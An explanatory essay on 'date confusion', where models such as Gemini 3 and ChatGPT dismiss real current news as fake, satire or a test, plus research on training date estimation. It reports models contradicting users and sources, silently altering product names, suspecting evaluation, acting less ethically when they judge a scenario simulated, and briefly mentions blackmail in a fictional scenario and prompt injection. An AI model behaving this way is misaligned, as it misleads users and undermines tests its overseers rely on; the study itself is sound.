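A model should drop its own estimate of the date when a reliable one appears, but some models reject the new date. They may describe a real news article as fake, satirical or part of a test. This expressed doubt that the present date is real is called date confusion.

### Gemini 3 and Andrej Karpathy

Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes Karpathy's account. When he told the model it was 2025, it accused him of trying to trick it. He gave it articles and images from that year, and it replied that they were all fake. It listed supposed "dead giveaways" that AI had generated real Wikipedia entries, and cited tiny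 details in Google Image Search thumbnails as signs that those were AI-generated too. Karpathy then noticed he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the internet and accepted the date.

Some of this resistance may have been reasonable. Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with a stale system prompt, and a date in a system prompt is normally better evidence than a user's word. The other evidence came from Karpathy himself, who could have faked it. But Gemini 3 Pro's training data run to January 2025, and models usually come out months after their data end. Even before Karpathy typed anything, the model should have inferred that it was probably being used in 2025 or later.

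The model seems to have assumed that the present was around December 2024, when its training data ended. Search corrected this mistake after arguing with the model had failed.

### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Within hours, Brian Barrett of WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied it. The cognitive scientist Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot got the story right. They must have searched the web, since no training data could have contained an event only a few hours old.

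WIRED described the wrong answers as expected behaviour for models with old training data. Columbia University's Tow Center disagrees in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Perplexity's spokesperson gave WIRED a similar explanation, saying that the company's software had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computation on it.

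The retest is weaker evidence because Marcus found the problem apparently patched within a couple of hours. If OpenAI had fixed this story specifically, we could infer little from the correct answer on 5 January about how ChatGPT handles other breaking news. The Tow Center is still right that old training data can't be the whole cause, since every chatbot in the comparison had old data.

A failure to search explains why ChatGPT lacked the news, but not why it denied the news. An accurate answer would have been "I have no information about this". Perplexity at least described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", but it also told the user that claims of his capture probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. CJR warns that such answers could make people who have read accurate reports believe they have been manipulated.

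Three days after the capture, ChatGPT 5.2 rejected a correct source that a user gave it. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes asking why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the prize, which she received in 2025. ChatGPT told him that she had not won it and that he was probably thinking of the Sakharov Prize, a European human rights award. This false explanation was more convincing because she had shared that award in 2024. When Earp pasted in a passage from the *New York Times* that mentioned her Nobel, ChatGPT called it "factually wrong", suggested that the newspaper had confused the two prizes, and recommended a correction.

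### Real search results treated as fiction

Even when a model searches and finds the right information, the reasoning it writes before answering may treat that information as made up. Some apps let users read this reasoning or a summary of it. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026) collects examples from Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026.

When asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly answered Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning, it had noted that the search results came from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, and had concluded, "That screams alternate reality or satire to me." When asked about the leading language models, it described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real products, as fictional projections.

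Another question was about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. In its reasoning, the model described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and suggested that someone might be testing how it handled such scenarios. The prompt gave the correct date, 12 February 2026, but the model took this as further evidence of a test. It planned to answer as if the results were real, perhaps with a disclaimer.

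According to jefftk, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end, but spent a lot of time and text on these hypotheticals. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, saw the same pattern. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes her account of asking Gemini 3 to edit an issue. Although the system prompt gave the correct date in November 2025, the model's reasoning treated the newsletter as fiction set in the future and expressed doubt that GPT-5 existed. It then returned the requested edits with no sign of these doubts.

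These examples are good evidence that doubts about the date often appear in Gemini's reasoning, but they don't show a stable belief, because a model can write down a hypothesis and later ignore it. Users also share the strangest examples, so the collection can't show how common the problem is.

The doubts sometimes affect a model's output. In the forum post *gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview ignores system prompt constraints*, a developer describes using a small Gemini model to clean up speech transcripts. The model changed "Claude Sonnet 5" to "Sonnet 3.5" and "Opus 4" to "Opus 3", apparently because it treated unfamiliar names as mistakes. Someone reading the cleaned transcript could not tell that the speaker had used a newer name.

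Other posts on Google's developer forum show that the problem is older than Gemini 3. In *Time craziness from the past*, a user told Gemini 2.5 that it was 29 March 2025 and sent a screenshot of a phone showing the date, which the model called "hypothetical". The model continued to give the date as May 2024. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model attributed dates in 2025 to an error in the user's computer clock. When the user questioned this, it produced an apology and then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, from January 2026, a user complains that the model treated a 2026 date as a bug in a log.

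### Separating the errors

These cases involve four different errors, and a model can make one without the others.

| Error | Example | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from the wrong date | Gemini 3 assumes that 2025 has not arrived | Expect to be in use months or years after training |
| Giving new evidence too little weight | ChatGPT rejects the *New York Times* passage | Consider how often such a source is wrong about such a fact |
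| Treating "not in my memory" as "did not happen" | ChatGPT denies Maduro's capture | Report having no information, then search |
| Explaining surprise as fiction or testing | Gemini calls search results simulated | Treat consistent reports from several outlets as news |

Bayes's rule shows how the first two differ. Suppose a model gives a 1% probability to 2025 and 99% to 2024, and a user shows it an article dated 2025. The chance of seeing such an article might be 50% if the year is 2025, but only 2% if it is 2024, since the article would then have to be a hoax or fiction. The probability of 2025 rises from 1% to 20%. A second independent clue of the same strength raises it to 86%, and a third to 99%. A model that started at 90% would reach 99.6% after the first article. A model with a bad starting point can therefore still reach the right answer, but it needs more evidence.

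The second error can prevent it. If the model reasons that a hoaxer would produce exactly this kind of article, it treats the article as equally likely in both years. The article then doesn't change the model's estimate of the year, and a hundred more like it wouldn't either.

Someone who would fake one article would probably fake several, so Karpathy's later exhibits should have counted for less than his first. A search the model ran itself was more independent of him, so it made sense for the search to count for more.

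When ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture, it relied on an argument from silence, treating the event's absence from its training data as evidence that it hadn't happened. That argument fails for events after the training data ends, because the data can't mention them. It fails for the names in the transcripts for the same reason. In both cases the model knew it had been in service for some time, and could have used that to expect new events and products.

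A model can reasonably suspect a test, because researchers do give models false dates, for instance to test forecasts, and some real news is strange. But an invented scenario could contain almost anything, so any particular set of details is unlikely to appear in one. If several news sites agree on the names, dates and minor details of an event, the most likely explanation is that it happened. A correct date in the system prompt should have made Gemini's search results less surprising, since a search in February 2026 would return results from February 2026.

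### How DeepMind measured date confusion

The most detailed research on why models refuse to believe the date is a June 2026 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team used 800 prompts that asked a model to summarise documents dated 2026. Another model checked whether the reasoning or answer in each response expressed doubt that it was really 2026. The score was the percentage of responses that did.

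This measure is much better than a collection of anecdotes because the prompts are ordinary tasks that don't ask about the date. However, it counts a passing doubt in the model's reasoning the same as a false statement to the user, so a model with a high score could still produce mostly accurate summaries.

The team's previous post, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) after pre-training. The SFT used Google's own mix of examples. The production models had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The SFT-only and production models scored very similarly on tests of behaviours including cheating on programming tasks, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and awareness of being tested.

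The team had not expected this result and cautioned that it might not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini. A commenter suggested that Google's safety training by reinforcement learning may have been ineffective, in which case the result would reflect Google's methods and not SFT in general. This distinction matters less for date confusion, because the June post lists it among the traits that SFT-only Gemini already has, so reinforcement learning on the model itself is not necessary to produce it.

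### Changing the teacher

Developers often get the example answers for SFT from another model, called the teacher. To test whether the teacher mattered, the researchers trained the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts with different answers. They sampled the prompts randomly from the SFT data for Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one set of answers, and Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, both made by Chinese companies, wrote one each. The fourth was Olmo's original set, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Date confusion persisted only in the model trained on Gemini's answers.

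This rules out pre-training alone as the cause of the trait, because all four versions started from the same weights and so would all have had it. It also rules out the choice of prompts, which would have produced the trait in all four as well.

The result also suggests that old knowledge alone is unlikely to be the cause. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 both came out by March 2025, so they had no more knowledge of 2026 than Gemini did, yet their answers didn't teach the student model to doubt 2026 dates. How a teacher responds to unfamiliar dates seems to matter more than how recent its knowledge is.

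The students' scores broadly followed their teachers', but for date confusion the teacher always scored higher than its student, so the researchers don't think students simply copy every trait of the teacher. They also trained models on random mixtures of Gemini's and Olmo's answers. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, so a single unusual example is unlikely to have caused it.

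### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

The researchers next tried to find which answers carried the trait. They used another model to pick out the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and treated these differently from the other 9,266.

| The 734 date prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
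| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | No, almost unchanged |

The first two rows show that about 7% of the answers determined whether the model had the trait. However, the third row shows that removing those answers didn't remove the trait.

An imperfect search for date prompts can't explain this difference. If the search had missed some of Gemini's answers that expressed doubts about dates, they would have remained among the other 9,266 in both the second and third rows, yet the trait disappeared in the second. The two runs differed only in whether the model also saw 734 answers from Olmo's data, so those 734 must have taught it another way to handle dates, which outweighed whatever it learned from the rest of Gemini's answers.

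Van Adrichem and colleagues saw a similar effect in OLMo 2. The model named a different year when they changed the years in its SFT examples, but it still named a year when they removed those examples. In both studies, the model learned from the changed examples, but drew on other sources when examples were removed.

The DeepMind post is an informal update and appears to describe one training run per combination, so small differences in the scores could be noise. But the difference between replacing and deleting is large, and the team saw the same pattern for a second trait, blackmail in a fictional scenario, using prompts that involved role-play.

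### Competing explanations

The researchers think date confusion comes most strongly from Gemini's answers about dates, but also fits the rest of Gemini's style. According to a theory called the persona selection model, a model in training infers what kind of assistant would have written all its examples, then behaves like that assistant in situations the examples don't cover. If the remaining 9,266 answers still suggest a Gemini-like assistant, the trained model may doubt dates because Gemini does. This would explain why deletion failed, and the smooth effect of mixing is mild evidence for it.

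A simpler explanation is that the remaining answers contain faint versions of the same habit, such as excessive caution about unfamiliar facts, which a filter for dates wouldn't catch. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish between these two explanations. The results do count against a single "Gemini" persona whose traits all come together. For example, Gemini's tendency to express distress when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong fell when the prompts changed but hardly depended on the teacher.

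The team also considered subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The original form occurs when both models start from the same weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash didn't, so the researchers count their result as evidence against it. But *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes later work in which a teacher's attitudes passed to models from other families through ordinary instruction data, even after all of it had been paraphrased. Different starting weights therefore don't rule out a hidden signal of this broader kind.

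Blair blames reinforcement learning. She suggests that Google trained Gemini on so many tests that it now overestimates the chance that it is being tested, and that nobody fixed this because it raised the model's scores. In support, she reports that on a casual coding task, Gemini 3 estimated a 10% to 65% chance that it was being evaluated.

The SFT-only results show that a model can acquire date confusion without undergoing reinforcement learning itself. The confusion could still have begun with reinforcement learning on a teacher and then passed to later models through the teacher's answers. Google DeepMind notes that a trait a teacher acquires through reinforcement learning becomes easier to pass on.

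Another of the team's experiments bears on Blair's idea. For 2,327 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. There were three times as many of these prompts as date prompts, but changing or deleting their answers affected date confusion no more than the team expected. If a general suspicion of simulations caused the doubts about dates, these answers should have mattered more. It seems more likely that the doubts about dates come first, and that the model then offers a test or a simulation as one explanation for what it has seen.

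Training against prompt injection is another possible cause. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read, often together with false claims about the model's situation. A model trained to distrust such claims might also distrust true ones, including the date.

Nobody has directly tested whether training against attacks causes date confusion. In the teacher experiments, the student acquired date confusion from Gemini's answers to a general set of prompts, so it didn't need this training. Changing the 210 prompts on which Gemini or Olmo refused to answer also had no unusual effect on date confusion. The experiments are strong evidence about how date confusion spreads between models, but they don't show how it began, and training against attacks, like reinforcement learning, could have given it to the original teacher.

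### Other companies' models and newer ones

Date confusion is probably not unique to Gemini. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's June post ran a quick test on Google's open models Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B and on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B. The reader reported that the Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than Qwen did. The result is only suggestive, because the reader gave no figures and didn't have the team's 800 prompts. Still, this result and ChatGPT's denials both weaken the post's description of date confusion as something that other models don't have.

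Small Llama models show a related behaviour when a stated date is implausible. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, researchers searched for the system-prompt dates that lowered the models' test scores the most, and found that the drop came largely from refusals. Most of the refusals were generic, but 6 of the 25 they examined mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff. In one, the model's stated reason was that its knowledge had "stopped in 1963". The effect nearly vanished with plausible dates. A model is right to reject a date in the 1960s as today's, but that is no reason to refuse a multiple-choice question.

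The doubts can affect a model's behavior as well as its accuracy. Google DeepMind found that Gemini behaved less ethically when it treated a scenario as a simulation or puzzle in its reasoning.

It is unclear whether the newest models still doubt the date. Gemini 3.1 Pro did when DeepMind tested it for the June post. In August 2026, the forum post *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite is NOT an adequate replacement* reported that this newer small model tended to answer questions about recent products from memory, even though the user had put the correct date and the model's cutoff in the system prompt and turned on search. The post doesn't mention any doubt about the date, so the model may have accepted that time had passed without acting on it.

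Nobody appears to have published comparable scores for models released in autumn 2026. The gap between a model's training cutoff and the current date can also be larger now than in Karpathy's test, because Google took even longer after the cutoff to release Gemini 3.5 Flash than it did with Gemini 3 Pro.

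## Training a model to estimate dates

In Google DeepMind's experiments, replacing 734 training answers about dates removed a model's date confusion, but deleting them did not. Developers who want good date estimates therefore have to supply examples of them, either in pre-training or afterwards.

### Attaching dates to pre-training text

Most pre-training text reaches a model without a date. One article says the basketball player LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers, another says he plays for the Lakers, and nothing shows which is newer. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this by putting a label such as "year: 2014" in front of each sentence.

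The researchers started from T5, an older Google language model, and continued its training on a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2018. They took the dates from the articles' web addresses or page code. They hid a name or date in each sentence, and the model learned to fill it in. For comparison, they trained one model on the same sentences without date labels and nine models on one year each. The table shows how closely the answers matched the correct words, with 100 as a perfect score. The changing facts include which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for.

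| Training | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | Changing facts, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine yearly models | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year label | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The labels improved every score, though only by 1.5 to 2.4 points. A model with labels could also learn from new articles in a thirtieth of the steps that retraining would take, without losing older facts.

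Dhingra and colleagues trained their model to predict text given its date, but the model could also be used to estimate dates. It has learned how likely words are in a given year, which is the likelihood in Bayes's rule. Someone could put each year in turn in front of an undated text, multiply the probability of the text's words by the prior probability of that year, and compare the results.

A more direct method is to hide the date label and train the model to predict it, as Rosin and colleagues did in 2022 with TempoBERT. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this brought sizeable gains in dating sentences. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes a later model trained on a similar task, document timestamping.

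All these methods need reliable dates for a great deal of text. A model can also memorise the dates of famous texts without learning anything about the language of the period.

### Training in chronological order

Developers normally shuffle their training text. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) tested putting it in date order instead. They invented 25,000 people and wrote records about each one for many points between 2000 and 2024, such as "In 2010, John Ivy Bi was born on December 17, 1979". The records also gave each person's university and employer, which could change. They then trained small models on the same records, either shuffled or in date order.

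The models trained on records in chronological order were accurate on the newest facts but quickly lost accuracy on old ones. They did badly on questions about 2005, even though every record began with its year. The models trained on shuffled records did well on every year.

Zhao and Zhu explain this by measuring how much the year helps to predict a fact:

benefit of the year = lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with it

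Loss here is the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. In a short stretch of ordered records, hardly anyone changes jobs, so the year adds almost nothing once the model knows the person, and the measured benefit was close to zero. In shuffled records, a person's employers from 2005 and 2020 can appear side by side, and the model can tell them apart only by the year.

Shuffled text with dates is therefore better for teaching a model to date documents, because the model has to connect facts to years. But the models that read text in order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a new fact, and they gave the latest answer when a question had no date. Zhao and Zhu got most of the benefits of both methods by shuffling the older records and ordering only the recent ones. Further training of this kind raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B on undated questions about current facts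 from 42% to 98%.

A model can name someone's latest employer without being able to infer what year that job dates from, let alone today's date. Most of these experiments also used neat yearly records, which are rare on the web.

Training order also leaves a trace in a model's activations. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports fine-tuning a model on six datasets, one after another. Afterwards, the model's activations for the six datasets lay along a line in roughly the order of training, and they remained distinguishable even after 30 more passes through all the data mixed together. If a developer trained a model in date order, the model might be able to use this trace to identify which of its facts are newest. But the trace reflects when the model was trained on a document, not when the document was written, so a 1911 encyclopedia would appear to be the newest source if the model were trained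 on it last.

### Models that stop at a fixed date

A stricter approach is to train a separate model for each year and leave out all later text. Economists build most of these models, because they want forecasts without leakage. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and about 100 billion tokens each. Each pre-training run took about 2,000 hours of GPU time, or roughly 24,000 for all twelve. That is little compute by the standards of commercial models, but these models are also much smaller, with 1.3 billion weights each.

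Later knowledge can get in by several routes, and each needs its own precaution.

- Fine-tuning examples usually come from modern people or models. Yan and colleagues instead had a modern model write about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs for each year from that year's documents. A script rejected any pair with words that were not in the source document or on a list of connecting words such as "and".
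- The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can give a new word a token of its own. The developers of *SciTBERT* (2026), a family of scientific models for 2013 to 2025, therefore trained a new tokenizer for each year.
- Scans of old books contain modern additions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still writes "Digitized by Google".

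A model whose training data ends early can still perform as well as others of its size. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), the original ChronoGPT and its sister model ChronoBERT matched or beat GPT-2 and BERT, two well-known early language models. He, Lv and colleagues later added conversational versions in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025).

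A family of such models could help to date a text. An article about Covid-19 should be much harder to predict for a model whose training data ends in 2018 than for one whose data ends in 2020, and Yan and colleagues found a clear change in perplexity at each model's cutoff. This gives the earliest date the text could have been written but not the latest, because the 2024 model was also trained on plenty of older text and can easily predict an article from 2015.

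The years assigned to DatedGPT's training data would make poor labels for teaching a model to estimate dates, because Yan and colleagues sorted web pages by the year a program collected them. A page collected in 2015 might have been written in the 1990s.

Ending a model's training data at a certain date also doesn't teach the model that time has passed since then. When Yan and colleagues asked their 2024 model about Claude Code, which came out in February 2025, it made up an answer instead of saying that the name was unfamiliar.

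Faro and colleagues combined six small models of this kind, called experts. They trained each one on a different two years of web text, from 2013–14 to 2023–24. When the user supplies a date, the system switches off every expert trained on later data and takes a weighted average of the others' predictions. On about 10,000 questions whose answers change over time, this reduced errors from future knowledge by up to 15%. On general tests, the combined system scored 5.6% lower than a single model trained on all the text.

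The system also relies entirely on the supplied date. If someone enters 2015 by mistake, it can't use anything it learned from later text, even if the conversation contains evidence that the date is wrong.

### Learning how words change

Programs built only to date texts can learn how the meanings of words shift. Before the twentieth century, for instance, "broadcast" usually meant sowing seeds. *Time-Aware Language Modeling for Historical Text Dating* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents TALM, a system built around such shifts.

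They first trained BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, separately on the texts of each period. This produced a different vector (a list of numbers representing meaning) for each word in each period. They then rotated the sets of vectors into line with one another, so that a change in a word's vector reflects a change in use. Finally, they trained the dating network to reduce the sum of three errors:

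loss = error in the period + distance from that period's word vectors + error in filling in hidden words

TALM had a macro-F1 of 85.0 on the Twenty-Four Histories, official Chinese chronicles divided among twelve periods, and 60.8 on Royal Society papers from 1660 to 1880, divided among eleven. The best of the other methods scored 81.6 and 58.2. Without the period-specific word vectors, TALM's score on the Histories fell by 3.4 points.

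Wang, Liang and Ren (2025), in *Temporal-Aware Soft Prompt Tuning for Automatic Text Dating*, replaced the separate models with a single version of BERT that reads texts in pairs. It has three tasks:

- estimating how far apart in time the two texts are
- finding features that do not reveal the period, with the help of a second network that tries to guess the period from them
- filling in hidden words.

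The result then goes into a soft prompt, a set of adjustable numbers placed in front of the text, while the main network stays fixed. In TASPT, the best version of this system, only 3.4% of the weights change at this stage, which saves memory.

The table compares macro-F1 on the Twenty-Four Histories in the two studies. RoBERTa and Longformer are later relatives of BERT.

| Method | Ren and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
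|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.6 | 86.5 |
| RoBERTa | 80.8 | 87.5 |
| Longformer | 81.6 | 87.9 |
| TALM | 85.0 | 66.3 |
| TASPT | not tested | 89.1 |

TASPT leads Longformer by only 1.2 points, and by 0.8 on the Royal Society papers. TALM's score changed by far more than that between the two studies. Wang and colleagues attribute the change to TALM's random starting values, but when two runs of one method differ this much, a one-point lead is weak evidence of progress.

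The evidence that changes in meaning matter is also hard to interpret. When TASPT was trained without the task of estimating the time between texts, its score fell to 47.2, far below that of ordinary BERT, which was never trained on that task. The 42-point drop may show that the rest of TASPT works badly without the task, rather than how much changes in meaning contribute.

A more basic problem with both studies is that most books appear in both the training and the test data, because the researchers cut the Histories into blocks of thirty sentences and divided the blocks at random. Only one of the Histories, Sima Qian's *Records of the Grand Historian*, dates from the Western Han, so a program that learns to recognise that book can correctly date every Western Han block. Chinese officials also usually compiled the history of a dynasty after it fell, so the names of Yuan emperors are a good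 sign of a Ming author. These clues don't help date an unknown letter. To find out whether the systems could do that, the researchers would need to test them on books and authors that were not in the training data.

### Moving a model's answers to one year

After pre-training, a developer can change which period's facts a model uses in its answers. Meta's LLaMA 2 was pre-trained on data up to September 2022, but in *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) found that its answers best matched the facts as of 2019. They collected 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers since 2000, and tried three ways of getting the largest version of LLaMA 2 to answer as of 2022.

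| Method | Match with 2022 answers (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No change | 17.2 |
| Prompt with the year and five examples | 27.4 |
| Fine-tuning on 2022 answers | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the latest answer the model knows | 25.7 |

The unchanged model scored 55.9 when answers from any year counted as correct, which means many of its wrong answers had once been right. The fine-tuning used 5,000 questions that the model already had some chance of answering correctly, because the goal was to bring out recent knowledge rather than add it. None of the questions mentioned a date.

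Fine-tuning on 2022 answers was barely better than the prompt, and it fixes one year in the weights, so a model still in use in 2025 would answer as if it were 2022. Developers can cause the same problem by accident. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on Natural Questions, an ordinary set of general questions, its answers moved towards 2017. Van Adrichem and colleagues changed the year a model named by shifting the years in its fine-tuning examples.

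The method in the last row is more useful for a model that has to judge its own position in time. It trains the model to begin its answer with "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year ..." and fill in the year, so the model practises estimating an effective cutoff for each question. The statement also stays true as the model ages. However, Zhao and colleagues scored the answers and did not score the accuracy of the stated years.

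### Documents about the model's own situation

A developer can also train a model on documents written to explain the facts it needs. For dates, such a document might describe the usual delays between a model's training cutoff, release and retirement, and explain why an unfamiliar product in a search result is probably just new.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used this method in 2026 to give Gemini 3 Flash positive traits. The team did not target dates, so its results show only how well the method works in general. The team first trained the model on synthetic documents that described Gemini as having these traits, a step called midtraining because it comes between pre-training and fine-tuning. It then fine-tuned the model on synthetic conversations in which an assistant showed the traits. The fine-tuning worked even in situations very unlike the examples, such as tool use and long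 conversations with a hostile user.

Midtraining was better than fine-tuning at teaching the model to name the traits, but the team's early versions could name them without reliably showing them. Similarly, a model trained on documents about dates might correctly explain why it is probably in use a year after its cutoff, then call a real news article fake. Training would therefore need to pair the documents with conversations in which the assistant accepts such an article.

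The team also spent many weeks on midtraining without good results, and it often damaged the model's other abilities. The team recommends starting from a model that has had only pre-training and mixing ordinary examples into the fine-tuning data.

Repeated patterns in the training examples also led the model to overgeneralize. The team wrote sensible examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of vague requests, but the model then asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?". Examples about dates could easily teach a model to add a warning about its cutoff to answers that don't depend on the date, such as recipes.

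### Rewarding good estimates

Reinforcement learning suits dating because software can check an estimate against the true date. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Time-R1*, used it to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on more than 200,000 *New York Times* articles from 2016 to 2023. The model sees a headline and summary, reasons in writing, and names a month. It does this five times for each article, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The main part of the reward is:

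reward = e^(−0.1 × months of error)

A guess of the right month scores 1, a guess that is off by one month scores 0.90, and a guess that is off by a year scores 0.30. For harder articles, the researchers started with a smaller penalty of 0.07 per month and raised it gradually. Related tasks included putting three events in order and estimating the time between two events.

Training on only four GPUs raised the average score across the tasks from 0.24 to about 0.65, slightly above that of DeepSeek-V3, a model more than 200 times larger. But Qwen's pre-training data may have covered many of these events, so the training could have improved its recall of them as much as its ability to infer a date.

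In a later stage, Liu and colleagues trained the model on news from after 2023, the year they treated as the end of its knowledge. They used 7,000 real articles from January to July 2024 and synthetic ones for later months. The model then scored higher than every other model in the comparison on real news from August 2024 to February 2025. However, that range is so narrow that always answering "November 2024" would score about 0.85 on average if the articles were spread evenly over the seven months.

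The reward also does not encourage the model to express uncertainty. Suppose the evidence implies a 60% chance of June 2019 and a 40% chance of June 2021. The model maximizes its expected reward by answering "June 2019", the same answer it would give if that date were certain.

### A design that combines these methods

None of these studies trains one model both to date documents and to estimate its own position in time. The design below would do both. Researchers have tested most of its parts separately, but the combination is only a proposal.

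The developer starts with documents that have reliable dates, such as archived letters. Each training example contains the text, the clues in it, the range of dates those clues allow, and a probability for each part of the timeline. The following example is invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Text | "We all squeezed into the Wilsons' front room to watch the Coronation last summer. Mother says she'll burn her ration book the day meat comes off." |
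| First clue | The only coronation while Britain rationed meat was on 2 June 1953. "Last summer" suggests September 1953 or later. |
| Second clue | Meat is still on the ration, so the letter is from before 4 July 1954. |
| Interval | September 1953 to 3 July 1954 |
| Probabilities | Before September 1953: 2%. September to December: 35%. January to March 1954: 35%. April to 3 July: 25%. Later: 3%. |
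| True date, hidden from the model | 14 February 1954 |

SFT on a few thousand examples like this, written by archivists or by a strong model and then checked, would teach the format. Reinforcement learning would then improve the model's probabilities, using a much larger set of texts labeled only with their true dates.

The developer deletes dates from headings and title pages and makes two copies of each text, one with the years in the body and one without. The model needs some texts with years so that it can learn to reason from phrases such as "which does not open until February 2000", but if every text had them, it could learn to copy the latest year it sees instead.

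**Holding out authors and years.** The developer puts all of an author's works in either the training set or the test set, which avoids the problem with the Twenty-Four Histories. The developer also keeps a few years, such as 1893 and 1931, out of the dating examples. If the model never answers with those years, it has learned a list of dates rather than a timeline.

**Choosing unfamiliar texts.** No reward can separate dates the model inferred from dates it memorised, and memorised dates will usually score higher. The developer therefore has to leave out texts the model recognises, using the same checks as someone testing the model.

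The reward is the negative of the ranked probability score, so a lower score gives a higher reward. If the probabilities in the example are right, they would score 0.48 on average, while putting 100% on January to March would score 0.70. Unlike the reward in *Time-R1*, this one encourages the model to report its uncertainty. Wang and colleagues designed TASPT's training penalty to treat larger errors more severely, but it is less suitable because it multiplies the ordinary penalty by 2.14 if the best guess is one period off and by 2.72 whether it is two or ten periods off.

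**Including texts from after the cutoff.** By the time a developer fine-tunes a model, there are usually a few months of documents newer than its training data. The developer can use them to teach the model to put most of its probability on dates after its cutoff when a text contains several unfamiliar names. The developer should train only on the model's answers, because training on the documents' words would extend the model's knowledge. A few months of text can't show how well the model will estimate dates two years after its cutoff. The developer could test this by first trying the method on an older model, such as the DatedGPT version whose data stops in 2018, with documents from 2019 to 2024.

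In the rest of the training, the model has to work out today's date in conversations that give a true date, a false date or no date.

| Date in the system prompt | Other evidence | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| True | Search results with unfamiliar news | Accept both the date and the news |
| Missing | None | Name the most likely year and give a range |
| Missing | A file from after the cutoff | Move the estimate to the file's date or later |
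| False by accident | Several independent sources with later dates | Mention the conflict and use the later date |
| False on purpose | Instructions for a role-play or a forecast | Follow the instructions without treating the date as real |

*TIME* (2026) mentions existing tests with dialogues and invalid timestamps, which could provide a starting point for the false dates.

When the date is missing, the software draws a hidden date at random from the period when people are likely to use the model, and scores the model's probabilities against it. The developer shouldn't write a fixed answer such as "2026", because it would go out of date as LLaMA 2's 2022 answers did. Over many draws, the model scores best by reporting the whole range of likely dates. Some of the dates should fall long after the model's expected retirement, so that it never treats a late date as impossible. The developer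 has to repeat this step for each new model, using the new cutoff.

The share of false dates in training also matters, because the model may learn it as a prior. In the earlier example, a December invoice raised the probability that the September system prompt was outdated from 2% to 29%. A model trained on conversations in which half the dates were false might start at 50% and reach 95% after the same invoice. It would then reject many correct dates because of one typing error. A model trained only on true dates could keep using an old default date even after reading a week of later news. The developer could include many false dates during SFT, so that the model sees enough examples of each kind, and then reduce them to a realistic share for reinforcement learning.

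## What a sense of time means for safety testing

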